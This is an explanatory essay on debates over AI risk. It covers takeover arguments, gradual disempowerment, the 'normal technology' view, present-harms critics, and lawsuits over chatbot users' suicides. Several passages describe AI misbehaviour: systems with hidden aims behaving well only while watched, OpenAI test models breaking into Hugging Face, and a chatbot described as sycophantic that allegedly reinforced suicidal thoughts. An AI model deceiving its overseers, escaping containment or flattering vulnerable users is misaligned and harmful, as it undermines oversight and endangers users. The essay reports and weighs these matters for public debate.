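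An argument with only two or three premises can err in the other direction, making its conclusion seem more likely than it is, because each premise can hide several doubtful assumptions. Carlsmith also worries that his account is "a very specific way things could go", since detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. Most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already fear AI. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This didn't reassure him much, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

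In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He has since joined Anthropic, according to *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), in which he speaks only for himself. Both numbers are judgements. They are useful mainly for locating disagreement, because someone who thinks 5 per cent is absurdly high or low can say which premise they would change.

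The weakest part of the argument is the claim, which Thorstad attacks, that training will produce systems willing to disempower humanity to achieve their aims. This weakness affects both the third and fourth premises. The Go results and later results support the claim that AI will surpass people at many tasks. Whether a takeover could succeed depends partly on how much of the economy runs without human workers, which people can observe as it changes. A system's motives are much harder to observe. No theorem shows that advanced AI will seek power at any cost, and no system has done so yet.

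Carlsmith suspects that his abstractions "might mislead" here. Good behaviour can't fully settle the matter, because a system with dangerous aims would cooperate with its overseers if it expected them to catch it misbehaving, just as a system with harmless aims would.

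## The argument that AI could break down society without taking it over

Some researchers think humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tries to take it. Companies would replace staff with AI, governments would automate their offices, and people would get more of their news and friendship from machines. None of these changes would look like a disaster by itself, but together they could make society too fragile to survive a shock, or leave people with no say in how society works. If this is right, many of the present harms that "AI ethics" researchers study are also early steps towards the existential catastrophe that "AI safety" researchers fear.

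### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), by a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

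Her account borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A small disturbance, such as an error by one AI model, can spread when other systems use the model's output and grow when they build on the mistake. People can also keep such a process going. If a government watches its citizens more closely, they may resist, and the government may respond by watching them more closely still. Near a tipping point, a small push can abruptly change the whole system.

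Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

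The story is a thought experiment with invented numbers, so it shows how harms could make one another worse but not how likely this is. Kasirzadeh also doesn't say how much damage would bring society to the tipping point, which makes her hypothesis hard to test. Any new layoff or fake video could count as a step towards collapse, and ten years without a collapse wouldn't be evidence against it.

Some of these harms already exist on a small scale. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 Scientific American essay by a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, notes that criminals have used AI to clone voices for crimes ranging from high-tech heists to ordinary scams. These crimes are serious, but they are far smaller in scale than a simultaneous blackout on three continents.

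Damage to shared sources of fact is harder to measure. Days before Ireland elected a president in October 2025, a fake news video showed Catherine Connolly, the left-wing favourite, withdrawing from the race. According to the technology newsletter Disconnect, the video imitated the national broadcaster and reached many thousands of voters before social media companies took copies down. Connolly won anyway, but a similar fake might have changed the result of a closer election.

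### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why markets and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that these institutions can't function without people. Businesses need workers, and workers spend their wages, so businesses make things that workers want. Governments need taxes, officials and soldiers, and they need most people to obey the law without being forced to. Even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders.

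AI could remove the need that companies and governments have for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. A calculator does the sums, but somebody still has to know which sums to do. AI may eventually do both, along with nearly all other mental work. A company that insisted on human judgement would then lose business to rivals that didn't. If taxes on AI profits funded the government, and AI systems ran its offices, police and army, the government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself.

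Kulveit and colleagues' closest real example is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or another resource instead of its citizens' taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the rich and the army, and it has less reason to listen to anyone else. The comparison is helpful, but oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway grew rich on oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Many countries will also have such institutions before AI does most of the work.

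In this argument, society could break down even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The owners, each trying to keep up with the others, could produce a world that few of them wanted. Because this doesn't require any AI system to seek power or disobey, as the takeover argument does, technical work on misalignment would not be enough to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income would solve the economic problem but make people depend on a state that no longer needed them. They describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have less and less influence, and a worse one, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. In the worse case, people might live like "cattle in an industrial farm", without understanding the systems that feed and house them.

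Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruins the people who believe it has usually died out with them, which limits how harmful a successful idea can be. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on without human believers, that limit would disappear. This argument is the most speculative part of their paper. Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot took on in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, which became training material for later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same character with little prompting. They admit that the character has done little harm.

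### From automated work to weaker political influence

The economic part of the argument is that as AI does more of the work, workers get a smaller share of income, which reduces their bargaining power and eventually their political influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of a similar sequence, which ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive. The flowchart is useful for finding places to intervene, but it isn't evidence that one step leads to the next.

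The data so far on whether AI is replacing workers are mostly reassuring. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" and that there was evidence of AI adding jobs. But Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) also quotes him saying that AI may already be replacing labour in some sectors, "especially for younger, less-experienced workers". A company can replace labour by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anybody, so the first effects may show up in hiring rather than unemployment.

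Hiring figures are difficult to interpret, though, because companies also hire less when interest rates are high or when they took on too many people after the pandemic. Economists can compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, but if the more exposed occupations are also the ones that hired too many people, the estimated effect of AI will include the slowdown caused by overhiring.

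Labour's share of income, the part of what businesses produce that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is also well measured. In the United States it fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the government began measuring it in 1947, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*. Output grew by 1.7 per cent that quarter, but hours worked by only 0.3 per cent. Pay rose by 2.6 per cent but was flat or slightly down after inflation.

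The timing suggests that AI didn't cause most of this fall. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts labour's share at 63.9 per cent in early 2000. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between about 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so more than half of the fall came long before ChatGPT. Gregory Daco, the chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record largely predate the AI boom and came from older kinds of automation, tighter control of costs and investment in equipment. In his account, AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer companies.

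In the 1990s, a handful of technology companies profited first, and wages rose later as cheaper software spread through the economy. AI might follow the same path. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages also rise at first, but then collapse before machines can do everything. If they are right, good wages in the next few years would not guarantee good wages later. But the model assumes that the tasks left for humans will shrink to nothing by a certain date, which is what people disagree about.

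The argument's next step is that a smaller share of income reduces workers' bargaining power, but the causation may run the other way. Researchers at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI, 2026), a think tank, argue that policy and political institutions affect wages far more than technology does. They say that AI threatens workers because employers already have too much power over them, and that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining power. If they are right, weak bargaining power helps to explain workers' low share of income, and new laws could improve both. Both explanations could be true, since a worker whom a company can cheaply replace has little bargaining power, whatever the cause.

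The final step of the argument, that less bargaining power leads to weaker political influence, is conjecture, and the most recent evidence is against it. AI companies and their supporters spent heavily on the US midterm elections of November 2026, but *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that they struggled to turn the money into victories. Darlene Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, received $4.5 million of this money and lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Democrats who strongly opposed data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

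Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "AI boosters" on its own scale. This is weaker evidence of a backlash against AI than it sounds, because Republicans in Congress already leaned towards supporting data centres, so any bad year for the party would have removed many boosters. Voters were also angry about prices and corruption. But the results show that a rich industry couldn't simply buy the outcome, even with labour's share of income at a record low.

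People also don't need a job to have political influence. Pensioners do little paid work, and governments compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still need everybody else's work, and that no democracy has ever been able to do without its population's work. Both points are true, but the second also means there is no direct evidence for the prediction.

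### Is AI a normal technology?

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), presents the best-known opposing view. It describes AI as a tool that people can shape and control, rather than something like a separate species. A "normal" technology can still be important, and the paper also calls electricity and the internet normal. It uses the phrase to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

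The prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. A review on the law site Jotwell gives a legal example: building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading most law firms to use the tool is diffusion, which is usually the slow part. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around them. Narayanan adds, in slides of the same title, that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it will be useful. For example, a model may do well in a law exam and still be a poor assistant to a lawyer.

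When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in the essay surged. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the follow-up published that September, called this strange and asked how good people's evidence could have been if one product changed their minds about the future of AI. By the same reasoning, one impressive model wouldn't refute the essay's view. Evidence about how quickly organizations change the way they work would be a better test, and the limited displacement that Barr describes fits that view so far. But companies are investing as if change will be fast. Roytburg reports that US net imports of the large computers used for AI reached a rate of $450 billion a year in 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023.

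Slow diffusion of AI is a good reason to doubt Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, in which jobs disappear too quickly for workers to retrain. It is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a slow catastrophe. Slow diffusion would give institutions time to adapt, as they did after earlier inventions. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. If they are right, past adaptation is less reassuring, because institutions adapted in people's favour under a pressure that AI would remove. Historians would have to judge how much of the credit belongs to that pressure and how much to people who fought for their rights.

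### People who fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for leaving those fights out. Their accounts include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but almost none that makes things better. History suggests that people who lose out to machines resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the textile workers were.

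Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues expect. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of its economy, and the United States has mostly left AI companies alone, so AI will probably affect them differently. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that countries that hold back on AI may fall behind those that don't, both economically and militarily.

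The midterms fit Jedlička's account better than that of Kulveit and colleagues. But resistance can fail. The machine-breakers had little lasting success, and Kulveit and colleagues think an AI-run police force might predict and stop a revolt before it began. Jedlička also warns that conflict between those who profit from AI and those who lose by it could do great damage, possibly before very advanced AI exists, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can bring the bank down. If the public believes that AI caused a round of layoffs, it may not matter much whether it did.

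### Losing the habit of judgement

Some critics also fear that AI could make people think less for themselves. The Scientific American essay that mentions voice cloning argues that the real danger is "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". People constantly judge whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch, and they may get worse at it if they leave more of these decisions to AI. Recommendation software also makes people less likely to discover things by chance, such as a book that nobody would have predicted they'd like. If students let ChatGPT write their essays, teachers lose one of their main ways of teaching critical thinking.

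The claim about practice is plausible, since most skills fade without it, but the essay offers no measurements. People might also use the time they save to think harder about other things. The essay also reassures readers that AI is far from being able to plan the steps of a complicated scheme. That looks outdated after AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, but the essay's main argument doesn't depend on it.

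The essay accepts that "the human species will survive such losses", so this isn't an existential risk in Ord's sense. But it could make an existential risk worse, because a public that had stopped weighing evidence for itself would be slower to notice that it was losing influence and more likely to ask an AI system whether it should worry.

### When the damage would become permanent

Societal breakdown is an existential risk only if humanity can never recover from it. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would last, and the world's economies recovered from Covid. A global collapse would be harder to repair because no region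 would be left to help the others, but survivors with books, tools and farmland could still rebuild over generations.

Kulveit and colleagues have a better explanation of why the damage might last. Even terrible governments have always needed people, and they eventually failed if they couldn't meet people's basic needs. A government that got its work, money and soldiers from machines could survive without meeting those needs. The damage would become permanent once people's refusal to cooperate no longer mattered. That point is some way off, because a general strike could still bring any country to a halt and soldiers can still disobey orders. AI would have to do physical as well as mental work to change that.

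Long before then, dependence on AI could become very expensive to undo. Disconnect, which dismisses superintelligence as a fantasy, still warns that generative AI could spread too far to be rolled back. Jedlička compares early decisions about AI to Britain's choice of a standard railway gauge in 1846, which shaped the network from then on. But a country can replace its tracks if it is willing to pay. Dependence on AI would be an existential catastrophe only if people lost the power to choose to undo it.

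Labour's share of income can't show how close society is to this kind of breakdown, because it fell for decades while humans were making all the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking more direct signs, such as how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how large a part they play in courts and security forces.

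## The argument that the harms that matter are those done to people now

Many critics of AI think the harm it does today deserves more attention than any future catastrophe. They make four claims, and a person could accept some without the others. The first is that present harms are documented, whereas extinction is conjecture. The second is that the victims are identifiable people with a right to redress. The third is that companies and officials cause the harm, so describing AI as an independent actor hides their responsibility. The fourth is that AI systems are dangerous because they are unreliable, rather than because they are all-powerful.

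Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who came to the United States from Ethiopia as a refugee, has made versions of all four. She co-led Google's team on AI ethics until 2020, when the company forced her out over the paper on large language models she had written with Bender and others. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna became director of research. Gebru gave several interviews in the autumn of 2026. One of the fullest is *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), published by 澎湃新闻, a Chinese news site known in English as The Paper.

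### Documented harm and conjecture

When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thought the interviewer should have asked Coxon whether that was all he had. Ball says anyone could have made up the same story without inside knowledge. He wants urgent laws against harms that are already happening, including fraud, sexual images of children, the copying of artists' work and fake videos that subvert elections.

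People who fear extinction largely agree with him about what today's AI can do. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by Bengio, concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

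But researchers can test for all of those abilities, so the forecast is more than a guess. Nobody has documented a full-scale nuclear war either, and few people think that makes it a poor subject for government policy. Gebru also takes some future disasters seriously. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. Musk replied that climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could. Gebru's question makes sense only if a disaster can deserve attention before it happens. She could fairly add that scientists have measured global warming for decades, while nobody has observed even a small AI takeover.

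AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, objects to putting numbers on such a risk. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) point out that the probability of heads comes from tossing coins many times, whereas the probability of human-level AI by a certain date comes from experts' opinions. They call this "false precision". Their objection is a good reason to distrust a figure like Hubinger's 10 per cent, but it also means no one can be confident that the true figure is tiny.

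The evidence for documented harms also has limits. A court file can prove that police arrested the wrong man, but not how often this happens. Some of the present harms on Gebru's list, such as the addictive effect of chatbots on children, are much harder to establish than a mistaken arrest.

### People with a right to redress

If police wrongly arrest a man, he can sue, and if management software underpays a worker, she can claim the missing wages. Nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, but present victims have a special claim because somebody has already wronged them and can still compensate them.

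Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, says in an interview quoted by the blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that AI already threatens or shapes the lives of low-paid workers, black people, women, disabled people and others. She argues that waiting for a danger that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the danger to everyone else didn't matter. This is a strong objection to anyone who would put off dealing with present harms, but it has less force against people who want action on both present harms and threats to humanity as a whole.

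Loi and colleagues object to the reasoning that leads some philosophers to rank extinction above everything else. On that reasoning, if there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will end humanity, multiplying it by all the people who might ever live gives an expected loss larger than any harm confined to the present. Loi and colleagues reply that basic rights can't be overridden just to produce a larger total benefit. A court may not jail an innocent woman because it would slightly benefit a million strangers, and by the same principle a company may not violate people's rights today because it is helping to save future generations.

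They are right that the sum leaves out something important, but the case for worrying about extinction doesn't need the sum. Coxon and Hubinger think extinction could happen within about a decade. Most of the victims would then be people alive now, with the same rights as anyone else. Nobody can name them individually as victims yet, but the same is true of the patients drug regulators protect by testing a medicine before it goes on sale.

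The demand for redress also doesn't fit every present harm. In an August interview for Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Gebru discussed bias in the text that AI companies use for training. She said that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that even Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male". A chatbot that repeats those views to millions of people may damage how they see one another, but it would be hard to say who should pay whom.

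### Who is to blame for what a machine does

Gebru told The Paper that the models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's test did what its researchers had trained them to do, which was to exploit security flaws. She said the models could not have reached the internet if OpenAI had isolated the test properly. She finds it absurd to call this a superpowerful AI getting out of control, and would rather ask why the testers managed the test so badly.

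Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, agrees. As Ball reports, she points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

These critics think the way people talk about AI helps companies avoid blame. Ball notes that a report OpenAI commissioned from an outside agency about the break-in described the AI agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" working on "R&D projects". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich told him that the report never described the companies as investigators with norms and ethics of their own. Gebru had already told The Markup years ago that humanlike language allows companies to "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". She now worries that if a chatbot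 says something dangerous to a child, its maker will argue that the chatbot, not the company, said it.

Blaming the chatbot would be a bad excuse for a company even if the chatbot really were an independent actor. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody told the dog to inflict, and employers often have to answer for what their staff do. A company that knows its system may act in unexpected ways has more reason to take precautions before selling it. People can therefore hold companies fully responsible without settling whether AI has agency.

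Holding OpenAI responsible doesn't remove the danger either. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already given reason to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. OpenAI could therefore have foreseen the danger, which makes its carelessness worse. But the models' abilities were also part of the cause, because the same mistake with a weaker model would not have led to an attack.

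Gebru's account is compatible with the models being misaligned. OpenAI trained its models to break into computers, and they broke into some that it didn't want them to touch. It is reasonable both to blame the company for this and to worry about the models' aims.

### Does "artificial intelligence" name anything?

Emily Bender goes further than most of these critics and rejects the term "artificial intelligence". She argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and it never has". John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term in a proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. They needed a label that would tie together several unrelated problems, appeal to a funder, and distance them from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess,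 translate, recommend films, match photographs of faces and produce text.

Bender says that the systems that fold proteins, win at chess and hold conversations are separate and that people built them for different purposes. She thinks that using one name for them all creates the illusion of a single thing that could learn almost anything. She also distinguishes three meanings of "generalization" that are easy to confuse. A system may work on new examples of the task it was built for. An algorithm may be useful for many tasks if engineers train it separately for each one. Or a system may learn as flexibly as a person does, a goal that many researchers hope to achieve and that Bender considers bad science.

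This is useful advice for anyone who reads about AI. Success at predicting protein shapes is not evidence of whether a face-recognition program will match the right man, and a law about "AI" that doesn't specify which systems it covers may cover too much or too little. The advice also supports the claim about responsibility, because "AI denied her loan" leaves out which program did it, who sold it and which bank chose to rely on it.

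Her description is less accurate for the newest language models. The same model can translate a letter, write a program, help to prove a theorem and look for security flaws without being retrained. It may still learn far less flexibly than people do, but it is one system rather than a collection of separate machines under one label. The argument for existential risk doesn't depend on the label "AI" either, because Carlsmith defines the systems he is worried about by what they can do.

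### Are human failings the real danger?

If people are responsible for everything that goes wrong with AI, it may seem that the way to prevent a catastrophe is to make people behave better. Swoboda and colleagues found versions of this idea throughout the press. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, for example, blamed many of AI's risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". They call it the Argument from Human Frailty. "Frailty" includes limited knowledge, bias, forgetfulness, selfishness and recklessness, and also the failings of organizations. It can affect how people design a system, how they use it and how they regulate it. In a slightly simplified form, the argument goes like this:

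1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human failings play a part.
2. If that is true, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway, whatever one thinks about existential risk.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

Therefore, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

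Swoboda and colleagues find the last step unconvincing. Society can work on human failings and takeover scenarios at the same time, and it may need to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. In the case of the break-in, for example, an engineer has to think about what the model might do without its safeguards to know which ones nobody should turn off during a test.

They also doubt that human failings always play a part. Several groups of researchers, unaware of one another, might each do careful work whose results are dangerous when combined. A defender of the argument can say that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But if every possible mishap counts as a human failing, the first premise is true by definition and gives no guidance about what to do.

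People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that humanity can judge the risk accurately. If superintelligence is as dangerous as some fear, there may be only one chance to get it right.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing ordinary human failings would prevent many serious harms, which is probably the most valuable part of the argument. Better security at OpenAI would have prevented the break-in, whatever one believes about superintelligence. But showing that a disaster requires carelessness is not very comforting, because companies that are racing one another can be expected to be careless.

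### Can a system be both capable and unreliable?

The Paper asked Gebru about an incident that the American press had recently reported. A US military patrol at sea had prepared to stop and board a merchant ship because a report said it was carrying nuclear material. At the last moment an officer discovered that an AI system had written the report and that it was wrong.

Gebru blames the incident on the belief that companies are building a "machine god", which encourages people to trust AI when lives are at stake. She would hold a company responsible if it advertised its product misleadingly or pushed it for unsuitable uses, and users responsible if they acted on intelligence they hadn't checked. Her claim that two countries almost went to war is an exaggeration if a patrol only called off a boarding, but she is right about the kind of danger, because a system doesn't need to be powerful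 to start a conflict if the people with the weapons believe its output.

Gebru explains the error with the "stochastic parrot", the image that gave her 2021 paper its name. A parrot repeats words without understanding them. In her view a language model does the same with patterns in text, so nobody should rely on its output, even when it happens to be true. She thinks nothing companies have added since GPT-3 has changed this basic mechanism. Hanna and Bender went further in a 2023 Scientific American essay, writing that such models don't understand text and cannot reason. They complained that nobody could test OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 solved problems it hadn't seen in training, because the company kept the training data secret.

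Mathematics has since provided a way to test whether language models can reason without access to their training data. As Alexander noted in his reply to Pinker, an AI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It can't have copied the solution from its training data, because nobody had solved the problem before. The claim that language models can't reason therefore no longer holds in any sense that matters for predicting what they can do, though critics can still say that the model doesn't understand mathematics as a person does.

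*Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) describes AI systems that are excellent at some problems but fail surprisingly at similar ones, so doing well at some tasks doesn't show that they are reliable. An employer can learn a lot from a person's exam result because skill at one task is often a good guide to skill at related tasks, but it is a poor guide with AI. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that there is no easy fix.

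Capability is the best a system can do, and reliability is how often it does well enough. A mathematician can use an unreliable system to write a formal proof, because a computer can check every line and reject a thousand bad attempts before accepting a good one. A naval officer reading an intelligence report or a patient asking a chatbot about chest pain has no such checker. Small errors also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time.

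Unreliability therefore makes AI more dangerous in a hospital or a warship. For now, it may also make a takeover less likely, because a system that often makes mistakes would probably give itself away. But an unreliable system can still do great damage when failure has few consequences and an attacker can keep trying. If a program succeeds in only 5 per cent of its attempts to break into a network, and the attempts are independent, it will almost certainly get in at least once in a hundred tries.

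Gebru and Mitchell are right that AI is unreliable, but this doesn't show that it isn't powerful. The most worrying systems may be both powerful and unreliable, because people see their impressive results and trust them with work at which the systems will sometimes fail badly.

As a remedy, Gebru would like small organizations around the world to develop small models for particular tasks. She dislikes calls to "slow down AI" because they assume that AI can only develop toward ever larger models. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), she praises Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organization that builds language-revival tools on a small budget. A tool with one job is easier to test than a chatbot that people can ask about anything. It is unclear, though, who would persuade the largest companies to give up the general models that have made them rich.

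### How far "individual harm" describes these critics

Much of what these critics worry about is harm to groups or to society, although people often describe their side of the debate as mainly about harm to individuals. Hanna and Bender put wrongful arrests and fake pornography at the top of their essay, and these do harm individuals. But they also warn of heavier policing of black and Indigenous families, which harms groups, and of a flood of synthetic text that makes every source harder to trust, which is a form of societal breakdown.

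Gebru talks at least as much about power as about individual victims. She objects to AI companies working with the US military, to their data centres' use of water, and to a few firms deciding how everyone else's technology will work. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, has similar priorities and argues that the industry's talk of doom and salvation draws attention away from data centres and "AI war machines". AI used in war could kill far more people than faulty chatbots could.

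These critics all focus on harm that companies and governments are doing now, or could do with the systems they already have. "Present harms" is a better name for it than "individual harms". The critics disagree about almost everything else, including superintelligence. Gebru told Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist". Marcus thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he rejects the idea that they will kill everyone by 2030, and worries more about the power OpenAI and Anthropic are gathering in the meantime.

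In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Mitchell called the destruction of humanity by a superintelligent machine "very unlikely and speculative", partly because she didn't believe that such a system would fail to care about human values. This prediction about the machine's goals needs as much support as Yudkowsky and Soares's opposite prediction.

AlgorithmWatch's position is the closest to that of people who fear existential risk. Loi and colleagues take long-term dangers seriously. They argue that human rights violations weaken democracy, that weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and that humanity then can't deal with threats to its existence. They consider this about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilization as misalignment. They offer no more evidence for the whole chain than Kasirzadeh does for hers, but if they are right, protecting people from harm today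 also helps protect humanity later.

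## Evidence of harm to individual people

Critics who put present harms first say that those harms are documented, but some are documented much better than others. It is often easy to show that someone was harmed and that an AI system played some part. It is harder to be sure that AI caused the harm, because that requires showing that the person would have been fine without the system.

That question is hardest to answer for chatbots and mental health, the subject of the best-known cases. It is easier to answer for wrongful arrests, biased software and fake sexual images. Job losses also hurt individuals, but economists study them using different evidence.

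### Lawsuits over chatbot users' deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had been talking to a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play real or invented people. Some of the conversations were sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

According to slides from George Mason University (2026), the company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, like the songs and video games in earlier failed lawsuits. It also argued that product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products, doesn't apply to a service or to ideas. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead, but she didn't decide whether the chatbot contributed to the death of Garcia's son.

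A trial might have resolved that, but in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Character.AI went bankrupt in October. It had also struggled to earn money, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), so the bankruptcy does not establish whether its chatbots caused harm.

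Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents sued that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it took care. In the case, Raine v. OpenAI, the company replied that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. His parents say that ChatGPT also discouraged him from confiding in his family. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can give the same person both good and terrible advice.

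In February 2026, a California court grouped the Raine case with eleven others against OpenAI so that one San Francisco court could manage them. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Grouping the cases makes them quicker to handle but is not a judgment about who is right.

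The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists two teenagers, aged 16 and 17, and three adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, whose deaths led to lawsuits. Many of the complaints concern one model, GPT-4o. In seven suits filed in November 2025, plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released it too early, despite warnings from staff that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them too readily, which is dangerous when a user is wrong about something important.

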